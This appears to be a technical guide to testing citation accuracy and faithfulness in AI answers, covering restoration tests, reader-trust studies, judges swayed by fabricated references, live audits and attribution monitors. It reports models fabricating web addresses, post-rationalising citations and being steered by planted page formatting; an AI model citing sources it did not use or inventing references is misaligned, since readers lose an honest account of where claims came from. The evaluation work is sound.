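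- **Retrieval.** How well the passage matches the text, according to a keyword-based retriever and one that compares numerical representations.

The method adds the scores, using weights learned from training examples, and cites the highest-scoring passages. Buchmann and Gurevych tested it on CiteControl and on two datasets with longer answers, QASPER (questions about scientific papers) and GovReport (summaries of government reports). For the longer answers, they used an automatic checker to test whether the two top-scoring passages supported each statement.

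| Model | CiteControl, generation only | CiteControl, combined | Longer answers, generation only | Longer answers, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2% | 87.1% | 7.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 91.7% | 52.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9% | 90.9% | 44.9% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1% | 87.4% | 39.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 92.8% | 53.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 93.8% | 55.9% | 60.5% |

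The gains were largest for models that cited poorly on their own. Attention worked best on the longer answers, while retrieval worked best on CiteControl, where the question helps to find passages early in a chain.

Some of the gain on CiteControl may come from citing more passages. The combined method always chose one more passage than the question needed, while a model citing by itself often chose too few. The extra passage does not lower recall, and a deployed system would not have the number of passages each question needs. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of citations. The combined method also needs access to the model's attention values, which providers of closed models do not normally offer.

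### Asking the system to restore deleted citations

In a restoration test, the tester starts with a draft whose citations people have checked.

1. List every passage that supports each sentence, including passages the draft does not cite.
2. Delete the citation markers and leave the text unchanged.
3. Give the system the draft and the original passages, and ask it to add one marker per sentence without changing the wording.
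4. Confirm that the wording is the same, then compare the markers with the list.

If the draft comes from an earlier turn of a conversation, the tester has to delete the citation markers from the whole history, or the model can copy them. The prompt must also still contain the passages. The tester should include a sentence in the draft that no passage supports, such as "The tower has 1,665 steps", to see whether the system leaves it uncited, and score that sentence separately.

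Here is a possible result for a four-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Original | Restored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889." | [1] | [3] | Different passage that supports the claim |
| "It is 330 metres tall." | [2] | [2] | Right passage |
| "It served as an entrance to a world's fair." | [3] | None | No citation |
| "Tokyo Tower opened in 1958." | [5] | [4] | Wrong passage |

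A script that only looked for the original numbers would give the system one out of four, although the reader can verify two of the sentences. The tester should therefore report all four counts. If a single number is necessary, let $r$ be the number of right passages, $d$ the number of different but supporting ones, $w$ the number of wrong ones and $n$ the number of sentences that need a citation:

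$$S = \frac{r + d - \lambda w}{n}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ sets how much worse a wrong citation is than a missing one. With $\lambda = 1$, the example scores $(1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.25$. With $\lambda = 3$, it scores $-0.25$, which is worse than restoring nothing. If a system chooses a supporting passage with probability $p$, adding a marker improves its expected score only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 75 percent for a penalty of 3.

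A high score shows that the system can find support for a sentence, but not where the sentence came from. The system could restore citations equally well in a text by another model or a person. In Buchmann and Gurevych's experiments, a keyword-based retriever that had written none of the answers received each RepliQA question with its correct answer, and ranked the right passage in its top two 98.5 percent of the time. A restored citation can therefore be correct but post-rationalised, so testers should not treat it as a record of which sources the model used to write the draft.

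### Comparing answers with and without citations

Asking for citations might also change the answer. A model might leave out facts it cannot cite, which could make the answer more accurate but less complete. To measure this, the tester runs each question twice with the same passages and removes only the request for citations from the second prompt. Other instructions should stay, such as the one in the *VeriCite* prompt to keep all relevant details. If the prompt has worked examples, the tester should delete the citation markers from them but keep the text.

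Accuracy and coverage need separate scores because a single grade would hide trade-offs between them. Accuracy is the share of the answer's claims that are correct, and coverage is the share of expected facts that appear in the answer. Suppose a good answer about the Eiffel Tower should contain four facts. With citations, the system gives two of them and makes no mistakes, so its accuracy is 100 percent and its coverage is 50 percent. Without citations, it gives three of them and one false claim, so both scores are 75 percent.

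The tester should delete the citation markers from the cited answers before grading, because graders may favour an answer that has them. The tester can also check the claims in both the cited and uncited answers against all the retrieved passages, to see whether asking for citations kept the model closer to its sources.

Accuracy figures from citation benchmarks can't show whether citing helps. CiteControl's prompts always ask for citations, so it offers no comparison with prompts that don't. Van Dort and Heuss strengthened citing inside a model with little effect on correctness, which suggests that citing may do little harm to correctness, but they did not change the model's instructions.

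### Whether readers notice missing or random citations

A tester can check whether reviewers notice missing citations by showing some of them an answer with all its citations and others the same answer with citations deleted.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran a related experiment with 303 people. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The study's website added zero, one or five citations to each answer, which were either web pages found by searching for the answer or random pages from other people's questions. Ratings averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so readers still trusted uncited answers almost as much.

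The evidence on random citations is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the regression, having a citation raised trust by 0.394 points, but a random one lowered it by 0.268, so trust was about 0.13 points higher with a random citation than with none. The group sizes and the spread of the ratings give a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3 for that difference. The uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation, like the regression, treats each person's ten ratings as independent. Ding and colleagues directly compared random citations with none only for answers whose citations people had checked, and found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73).

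Random and valid citations also looked identical until a participant moved the mouse over them, which participants did for only 193 of 1,976 answers. Checked answers with random citations scored about 0.7 points below the average for answers with valid citations. If people checked a tenth of the answers, this would lower the overall average by only about 0.07 points. Much of the 0.268-point difference may therefore reflect differences between the two groups of participants.

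A larger experiment gives better evidence that invalid links raise trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether or not the links were valid.

People who choose between two answers may behave differently. In *Search Arena* (2025), supporting citations and irrelevant ones had almost the same positive association with users' preferences (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). But users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that people penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers of scientific answers may check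 sources more often, and they can see a mismatch with the reference list without opening any sources.

### Whether model judges accept fabricated references

Model judges can make the same mistake. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a test in which the tester adds a fake citation to the worse of two answers. The judge should still prefer the better answer.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions. They added fabricated studies and academic language to the wrong answers, and made the right ones casual or hesitant. They then tried warning the model in the prompt that citations do not make an answer correct.

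| Judge | Right answer chosen | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Gemma did no better than guessing. Without results for the unedited pairs, we can't rule out that some of the errors came from difficult questions or the hesitant wording of the right answers. In a partial control from the same study, the wrong answers from the same dataset sounded certain but had no citations, and the three judges chose correctly 92 to 99 percent of the time. The fabricated references therefore probably caused many of the errors.

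Claude corrected 62 of its 106 errors when it had the warning from the start, but only 28 when it got it afterwards, while reviewing its verdicts. In the review, it often identified a citation as fake but still defended its choice because the answer was relevant to the question.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, compared verdicts before and after they added citations or other signs of authority to the worse answer and removed them from the better one. The share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong was 3.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.6 percent for o4-mini, 12.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and 28.2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some verdicts might also have changed after a neutral rewrite, so these figures may overstate the effect of the citations.

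A model judge may find real references less persuasive than invented studies. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), researchers added real references that matched the general topic but not always the answer, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, did not favour those answers. Testers who use a model judge should therefore run the fake-citation test on it, with its own prompt, before relying on its grades for cited answers.

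## Testing live search products and research agents

Users of a live product, such as a chatbot with web search, normally control only the question. The same is usually true of research agents, which run many searches, read dozens of pages and write a long report with citations.

If a tester opens a cited page and the claim is not there, the model may have misreported the page, the page may have changed since the answer, or the product may have read a different version, such as an old copy in its search index or a short extract. Asking again may not show which of these happened, because the product runs a new search each time and may find other sources. A live audit can therefore show whether citations are correct, but it provides little evidence about whether they are faithful.

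### A procedure for live products

1. Ask each question in a new session, so that earlier conversations cannot affect the answer. Record the product, model, settings, country and time.
2. Save the answer with the full address behind every citation.
3. Save each cited page at once, both as it appears in a browser and as plain text.
4. Check that the page exists. Follow redirects, and look at the page itself, since some sites return an error message with a code that means success.
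5. Check each claim against the whole saved page, with a support checker whose error rates are known.
6. Repeat each question several times on the same day, and again some weeks later.
7. Where possible, repeat the test with retrieval under the tester's control.

Some failed checks have more than one explanation:

| Finding | Possible explanations | What helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The page gives an error | It went offline, or the model invented the address | A web archive |
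| The page opens but lacks the claim | The model misreported it, or the page has changed | An archived copy from around the time of the answer |
| The site blocks the tester's software | The page may be fine | Opening it by hand |
| A second run cites another page | The search results changed, or the model chose differently | Several more runs |

Pages that the tester could not read need a separate count. Treating them as failures may make the product look worse than it is, and dropping them without comment hides how much of the evidence is missing.

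For step 7, a developer can sometimes connect an agent to a search tool that returns only saved pages, which makes all the tests with fixed passages possible again. Otherwise, the tester can publish a page about, say, an invented water tower completed in 1931. Once the product cites the page, the tester changes the year to 1934 and asks again. If the product answers 1934, it got the year from the page. If it still answers 1931, it is probably using an old copy. The web server's log may show whether the product has fetched the page since the edit. The tester should label the page as a test and remove it afterwards, since other people can find it.

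### Fabricated and dead addresses

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often citations point to pages that never existed and so cannot support a claim. They requested each address that ten commercial models and agents had cited in answers to 100 research questions. An address failed if it returned an error or did not connect. They made an exception for one error code that sites often return to automated visitors, because nearly all of those pages were live.

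They then looked up every failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classified an address as stale, meaning the page had existed and gone offline, if the archive had a copy from any date, and as fabricated if it had none.

| System | Failed | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
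| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The ten systems fabricated between 3.0 and 13.3 percent of their addresses. Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents fabricate more addresses than ordinary models with search (10.7 against 4.8 percent), but they tested only two agents, and Gemini's supplied almost three quarters of the addresses. The other agent, OpenAI's, had a lower rate than most of the ordinary models.

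The method can wrongly label a real address as fabricated, because the archive does not contain every page. It can also miss a fabricated address if the site blocks automated visitors or shows an error page with a success code. Testers should remove tracking codes from an address before looking it up, because the archive may hold the page only under the address without them.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool that performs these checks, so the models could replace bad addresses before finishing their answers. On 435 expert questions, the share of failed addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

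These final rates are probably too low. The tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of addresses, and when the researchers opened a sample of 600 of these in a real browser, 11 percent were dead. Counting such dead addresses would add 1 to 2 percentage points to the rates. The breakdown also lists 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely fabricated, which does not fit a final failure rate of 0.6 percent unless it includes addresses that the model proposed and later dropped. With the tool, GPT-5.1 cited about 11 addresses per question, compared with 46 in the main experiment. The two sets of questions were not identical, but a tester should check whether correcting addresses with a tool like this leaves more claims without a citation.

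### References without a working link

Research agents also cite papers by author, title and year. Verifiers look these details up in bibliographic databases or ask a language model whether the reference is real. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such verifiers on references to computer science papers, some of them genuine and others invented or containing errors such as swapped authors, a wrong venue or a slightly altered title.

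The usefulness of a flag depends on how common bad references are. If a share $\pi$ of references is bad, and the verifier flags a share $d$ of the bad ones and a share $f$ of the genuine ones, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Kim and colleagues consider 2 percent a realistic share for conference submissions. The last column shows the precision if 13 percent were bad, close to the highest rate of fabricated addresses that Rao and colleagues found.

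| Verifier | Bad references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Precision at 2% | Precision at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's digital identifier (DOI) | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% | 23% |
| Rule-based lookup, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 80% |

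The last verifier's results are an upper limit, because Kim and colleagues developed its first stage alongside the benchmark. If 2 percent of references were fabricated, at least five in six flags from the other verifiers would be false alarms, so a person has to check each flag before anyone reports a reference as fabricated.

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more bad references but also flagged more genuine ones, often because a single database did not list the paper. A reference missing from one database should count as unresolved until the tester has checked others. Without database access, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9 percent of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1 percent of older ones.

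*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) introduced *CiteTracer*, a verifier with a separate class for references it can neither confirm nor refute. It caught 97.1 percent of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference submissions. That set contained no genuine references, so the result does not measure false alarms. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commercial detector GPTZero flagged 338, or 72 percent, of an earlier set of 467 real-world fakes.

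All these verifiers check only whether a reference is real and its details are right, not whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

### Real pages that still mislead

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied citations to pages that do exist. They collected 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask for expert advice on subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and programming. Over a period of no more than 15 days, they put every question to ten web-search models from five providers. They scored each citation from 1 to 5 on three dimensions and counted a 1 or 2 as a failure.

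| Dimension | Example of a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: does the page's purpose fit what the user wants? | A promotional page cited for a factual question | 5.1% |
| Suitability: is this type of source credible enough for the subject? | A personal blog cited for a medical question | 27.1% |
| Fidelity: does the sentence reflect what the page contains? | A claim that is absent from the page | 30.6% |

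Only the last dimension concerns whether the cited page supports the sentence. The other two matter because a sentence can accurately report a poor source. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

Models that did well on one of the two main dimensions, source suitability and fidelity, often did badly on the other. GPT-5 had a suitability failure rate of 8.0 percent and a fidelity failure rate of 42.3 percent. For a Claude Haiku model, the figures were 30.1 and 12.3 percent. Models from the same provider tended to have similar results, which suggests that the provider's search system matters more than the choice of model, though fidelity depended more on the model. Perplexity's reasoning model had a fidelity failure rate of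 18.0 percent, against 34.1 percent for its ordinary one, but their sources were about equally suitable.

The language model GPT-4o-mini made all the judgements, and it agreed well with people on samples of 200 (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.88). Missing pages are a bigger concern. The models gave about 1.27 million citations, and the researchers could evaluate 761,495 of them, or 60 percent. Many of the missing pages were on forums that block automated visitors, so Seo and colleagues regard their failure rates as lower limits. That is plausible for suitability, since forums are often weak sources. It is less clear for accuracy, because the models may have reported those pages more or less accurately than the others.

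The fidelity rate could also be too high. In most failures, the saved text contained no trace of the claim. The model may have invented the claim, but the page's main text may also have failed to load when the researchers saved it, or the page may have changed after the model read it.

### How failures add up over a whole answer

Seo and colleagues also counted responses in which at least one citation failed on any dimension. The share ranged from 71.3 percent for Claude Haiku, which averaged 5.3 citations per response, to 96.1 percent for a reasoning version of Grok, which averaged 9.0. The upper figure is a share of responses, although their abstract describes it as a share of users.

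Such high figures are possible even when most citations are good. If each of $n$ citations fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate per citation | Five citations | Nine citations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 37% |
| 10% | 41% | 61% |
| 20% | 67% | 87% |
| 30% | 83% | 96% |

In practice, citation failures are seldom independent. An answer on an obscure subject may have several bad citations, and one bad page may be cited for several sentences. Suppose that every response has five citations and 10 percent of all citations fail. If failures always occurred together, so that a response had either five bad citations or none, 10 percent of responses would be affected. If no response had more than one bad citation, 50 percent would be affected. The average is half a bad citation per response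 in both cases. With nine citations per response, the share of responses affected could range from 10 to 90 percent.

The formula can be far off. In Seo and colleagues' results, a Claude Sonnet model had a fidelity failure rate of 13.1 percent and averaged 12.7 citations per response. The formula predicts that 83 percent of its responses would contain a fidelity failure, but 62.9 percent did.

Failures clustering in the same responses are only one possible explanation for the gap. The number of citations also varies between responses, so the formula overestimates the share of responses affected when it uses only the average. If half the responses had two citations and half had 23, independent failures would affect about 60 percent of responses. The average of 12.7 may also include citations to pages that the researchers could not read. If they could evaluate 60 percent of this model's citations,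 as they did overall, about 7.6 per response would remain, and the formula would give 66 percent.

Testers should directly count the responses that contain at least one faulty citation and publish the number of citations per response. A product that adds a second good source to every claim has more chances to fail by this measure, although its readers may be better off. The share of claims without any supporting citation avoids this problem because extra citations cannot raise it.

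### Audits of search and news products

Published audits measure different things, so their main results are hard to compare. In an early audit from 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences from generative search engines, according to Rao and colleagues.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) examined the AI-generated summaries above Google's search results. They split the summaries into 98,020 small claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of them, mostly because the pages did not mention the claim. The quality of a source was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim. Nearly 30 percent of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so a tester cannot identify a summary's sources from the links below it.

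The improvement since 2023 is smaller than it looks from the two figures, because the newer one counts small claims rather than whole sentences. If each small claim has an 11 percent chance of lacking support, independent of the others, a sentence with three claims has only about a 70 percent chance of being fully supported. The two figures also come from different products and questions.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers about news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organisations in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 responses and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31 percent, according to a summary, also titled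 *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from Deutsche Welle (DW), a German broadcaster that took part. They found major accuracy problems in 20 percent. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76 percent of its responses, largely because of poor sourcing. These results are a year old, and all four products have changed since.

| Audit | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023 | Sentences that the citations fully support | 51.5% |
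| DW, on the EBU audit | Responses with serious sourcing problems | 31% |
| Xu and colleagues | Small claims that the cited pages do not support | 11.0% |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations that fail on fidelity | 30.6% |

Good citations might not make a good answer, since a summary can report its sources accurately but leave out an essential warning. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested whether citation quality predicted the accuracy and completeness of Google's summaries for medical questions, using GPT-4.1 to grade the summaries against criteria written by physicians.

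### Which of several good sources gets the credit

Two pages often support the same fact, as [1] and [3] do for the Eiffel Tower's completion date. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied which one a research agent cites. Their method also turns live searches into a controlled test. They had an agent based on GPT-5.4 search the web for answers to everyday questions and saved everything it received. They then changed one page, replayed the saved conversations with live search turned off, and had the model write only the final answer again.

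For each of 113 questions, the researchers chose two pages from the same search that supported the same fact. A person later confirmed this for 103 of the pairs. They rewrote one page of each pair both as continuous prose and as structured text with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. They also varied which page came first, for a total of 452 runs.

The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.84), from a base of about 2.7. The competing page lost almost none, and total citations per answer did not rise, so the extra citations probably displaced citations to other sources. In one pair, both pages explained that a passport must be valid for six months. The rewritten page received no citations as prose and three or four as structured text, while its competitor was cited in every run.

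It is less clear whether structure makes a page more likely to be cited at all. The chance rose by 4.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. The two versions also differed in some wording. When Selvam and Ghosh kept every word of the prose and only put each sentence on its own list line, the results were inconsistent, so formatting alone may not explain the effect.

Moving a page above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and did not raise it in a second set of 56 pairs. Citation rates differed much more by rank in the original searches, where the agent cited 85.1 percent of the pages in first place and 42.8 percent of those in fifth. Pages in first place are usually more relevant, so an audit that only compares ranks with citations will exaggerate the effect of rank.

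Selvam and Ghosh also regenerated 120 answers from identical input, and 15 percent of them changed in whether they cited the page. In a live product, the search results can also change between runs, so a single changed citation is not evidence that the page or the product has changed.

These results come mainly from one model and one search provider, with instructions that produced a median of 29 citations per answer. They also involve pairs of pages that agree, so either citation would be correct.

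### Pages placed to influence the answer

Anyone can publish a page in the hope that search products will repeat or cite it. Companies do this to promote their products, and some governments do it to spread false stories. A page written for this purpose has to appear in the search results before the model can cite it:

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

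If a misleading page appears in the search results in 10 percent of runs and the model cites it in half of those, the model cites it in 5 percent of all runs. A test with saved pages measures only how often the model cites the page when it appears (50 percent), while a live audit measures how often the model cites it across all runs (5 percent).

The measured effects on citations mostly concern the second factor. In Selvam and Ghosh's replays, structured text attracted half a citation more per answer. In Khan and Bhuyan's planted-phrase tests, copying four words of a claim into an uncited passage moved 3 to 15 percent of citations. Both results suggest that a page's author can influence which pages are cited. Neither experiment used false pages or measured whether the changes would help a page to be found.

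The best recent evidence on false stories concerns the answers these products give. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), they wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots corrected the false stories about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries in search results did less well but still challenged most of them.

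A similar test of citations would need to record why an answer cites a misleading page. An answer that debunks a story may correctly cite the page that spread it to show where the story came from, but citing the page as evidence that the story is true is a failure. Counting every link to an unreliable site would not distinguish these cases. To measure how much the page contributes to false answers, the tester can save the search results and run each question with and without the page in them. The page's attributable rate is the difference in how often the answer repeats the falsehood.

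## Acting on the results: monitoring, repair and training

The test results determine what a team can tell users, and some conclusions require two tests. If answers change to match edited values in the passages, the model is using those passages, but a planted-phrase test is needed to show whether copied words can make it cite a different passage.

| Results | What the tester can say | What would go too far |
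|---|---|---|
| The support checker accepts nearly all citations, and nobody has edited the passages | The cited passages support the claims | The claims came from those passages |
| Citations are supported, but the answer ignores edits | The system can give these values without its passages, and still cites passages that now contradict them | The original answers came from memory |
| Answers follow edited values, but citations follow planted phrases | The system uses its passages, but a citation is a poor guide to which one | The same share of ordinary citations is unfaithful |
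| Answers follow edited values, and citations ignore planted phrases | The system passed both tests, with the stated failure rates | Its citations are faithful |
| A claim survives the loss of its cited passage, but not of all supporting passages | Another passage could replace the cited one | The cited passage had no influence |
| A claim survives the loss of all supporting passages and still has a citation | The system cites unsuitable passages when evidence is missing | It does so when evidence is present |
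| Answers are right but lack a necessary citation | Readers cannot verify these answers from the citations | The model did not use the uncited passage |
| A live page does not contain the claim | The saved page did not support the claim on that date | The model misreported the page |

Each statement also needs to include the test conditions, as in "With dates moved by 18 to 40 years, 13.3 percent of 420 classifiable claims kept the original value".

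Value substitution needs a second answer for every claim. A cheaper monitor would score each answer as the system produces it.

### Scores based on removing passages

Most of the methods that need less computation use the model's own probabilities. Running a finished sentence through the model once (a forward pass) gives the probability of every token without generating new text. Software can therefore measure how probable the same sentence would have been with different passages in the prompt.

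Leave-one-out scoring removes one passage $d$ from the full set $C$ and records how much the log-probability of the sentence $r$ falls:

$$\text{LOO}(d) = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus \{d\})$$

Suppose the model gives "1889" a probability of 0.95 with all five passages, 0.94 if either [1] or [3] is removed, and 0.60 if both are removed. The leave-one-out scores of [1] and [3] are only 0.01 each, although removing both lowers the log-probability by 0.46. Leave-one-out scoring therefore makes redundant passages look unimportant, as the deletion tests did.

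Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce this problem by removing many passages at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the sources, which can be passages or single sentences.
2. For each subset, measure the probability $p$ of the original answer with only those sources in the prompt.
3. Convert each probability to a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
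4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sources were present, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. The weight of each source is its score.

Before the penalty, [1] and [3] would each get a weight of about 1.3 in the Eiffel Tower example, although removing either one from the full set lowers the logit by only 0.2. The fitted weights are larger because some of the random subsets lack both passages. The penalty helps because usually only a few sources matter. In one of their examples, 32 random subsets were enough to score 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica, two of which accounted for most of the answer.

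*AttriBoT* (2024) instead reduces the compute needed for leave-one-out scoring, partly by calculating the scores with a smaller model. The smaller that model is, the less its scores resemble those of the model under study.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a whole set of cited sentences $E$ at once. A citation is necessary if the statement becomes less probable without the cited text, and sufficient if it stays probable with the cited text alone:

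$$\text{necessity} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The sum of the two is $\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$. If [1] alone also gives 1889 a probability of 0.94, citing only [1] scores zero, because [3] gives the same probability when [1] is removed. Citing both scores about 0.46 if the two together give 0.95. The score therefore favours citing every redundant source. It is also less useful when the model can reliably produce the date without the sources, because if the probability never falls below 0.94, whatever the prompt contains, no choice of citation can score much above zero.

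A further method removes all the passages and looks only at the token where the value appears. Abbas and colleagues measure the change in entropy there, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token:

$$\Delta H = H(\text{without passages}) - H(\text{with passages}), \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If the model already assigns a high probability to 1889 without the passages, adding them barely reduces its uncertainty, so a small change suggests that the answer came from training. Comparing uncertainty with and without the passages takes two forward passes per answer, while ContextCite takes 32 to 256 per claim.

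### Ten detectors on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues used value substitution to label claims, then tested how well ten methods could identify the claims that came from memory. They compared the methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

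| Method | What it measures | Mean over six models | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Difference between the token probabilities with and without passages, at the value | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Entropy change | Change in uncertainty at the value | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| ConSens | Perplexity (average surprise per token) with and without passages | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Sufficiency | SelfCite's score for the cited text alone | 0.67 | 0.60 |
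| Sentence likelihood | Probability of the whole sentence with and without passages | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Leave-one-out, sum | Total of the drops for all passages | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Leave-one-out, maximum | Largest drop for any one passage | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Necessity | SelfCite's score for removing the cited text | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| NLI entailment | Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.51 | 0.53 |
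| TrustMargin | Likelihood margins between memory and passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The averages include Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had only six claims from memory. Without it, the entropy change averages 0.77 and the largest leave-one-out drop averages 0.60, so the ranking does not depend on that model. Most of the methods were reimplementations, but Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite itself on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random subsets per claim. ContextCite scored 0.507, no better than guessing.

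None of these methods was built to find claims a model makes from memory. ContextCite and leave-one-out measure how much a passage contributes to an answer's probability, and a passage can contribute little because another passage contains the same fact. Looking only at the value, such as a date, also helps because it may be just one of roughly a dozen tokens in a sentence, and averaging over the others weakens the signal.

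In the comparison, however, the software knew which value the tester had edited. A monitor would have to check every number in the answer and take the most suspicious one. For Qwen2.5-7B, doing this lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668. The edited value ranked as the most suspicious in 51.3 percent of answers, compared with 26.3 percent by chance.

A more basic difficulty is that a model can be able to produce the correct value unaided and still take its answer from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values unaided, but in 191 of those cases it reported the false value when the passages contained it. The AUROC was only 0.65 for these 220 values, against 0.81 for the values the model could not produce. A monitor is also most needed for the values the model could produce, since they account for 29 of the 35 claims from memory.

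### Why the entailment check failed

Abbas and colleagues call the NLI model's failure structural. They argue that a language model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so a support checker finds no mismatch. This is true of ordinary answers, in which a post-rationalised citation does support its claim.

But their experiment did not test that situation, because the NLI model received the edited passages, which no longer contained the original value. Qwen2.5-7B made 35 claims from memory, all with citations, and none of the cited passages contained the claimed value. A checker given "completed in 1893" and a claim of 1889 should have rejected the pair. Instead, the average entailment score was higher for claims from memory (0.329) than for claims from the passages (0.214).

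Searching the cited passage for the claimed value would have worked far better than the NLI model. It would have caught all 35 claims from memory and wrongly flagged only 3.5 percent of the cited claims from the passages, for an AUROC of about 0.98. The NLI model scored 0.53 on the same 408 claims, so it missed contradictions that could be detected from the passages. Three other NLI models did little better, which suggests that such models handle changed numbers poorly. A stronger checker might well have passed.

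In ordinary use, the value is usually still in the passage, so neither string search nor a stronger checker would be a good way to detect answers that come from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues' conclusion is therefore right, but it follows from the definition of a post-rationalised citation rather than from this result.

### When a flag is worth its cost

A monitor with a modest AUROC might still be useful if its most suspicious claims were usually from memory. Let $P$ be the precision of the flags, meaning the share that are right, and let a missed claim cost $c$ times as much as a false flag. A correct flag then saves $c$, and a false one costs 1, so the expected gain per flag is

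$$Pc - (1 - P) = P(1 + c) - 1$$

Flagging is worthwhile when its precision $P$ satisfies $P > 1/(1+c)$, where $c$ is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.25 if a miss is three times as bad.

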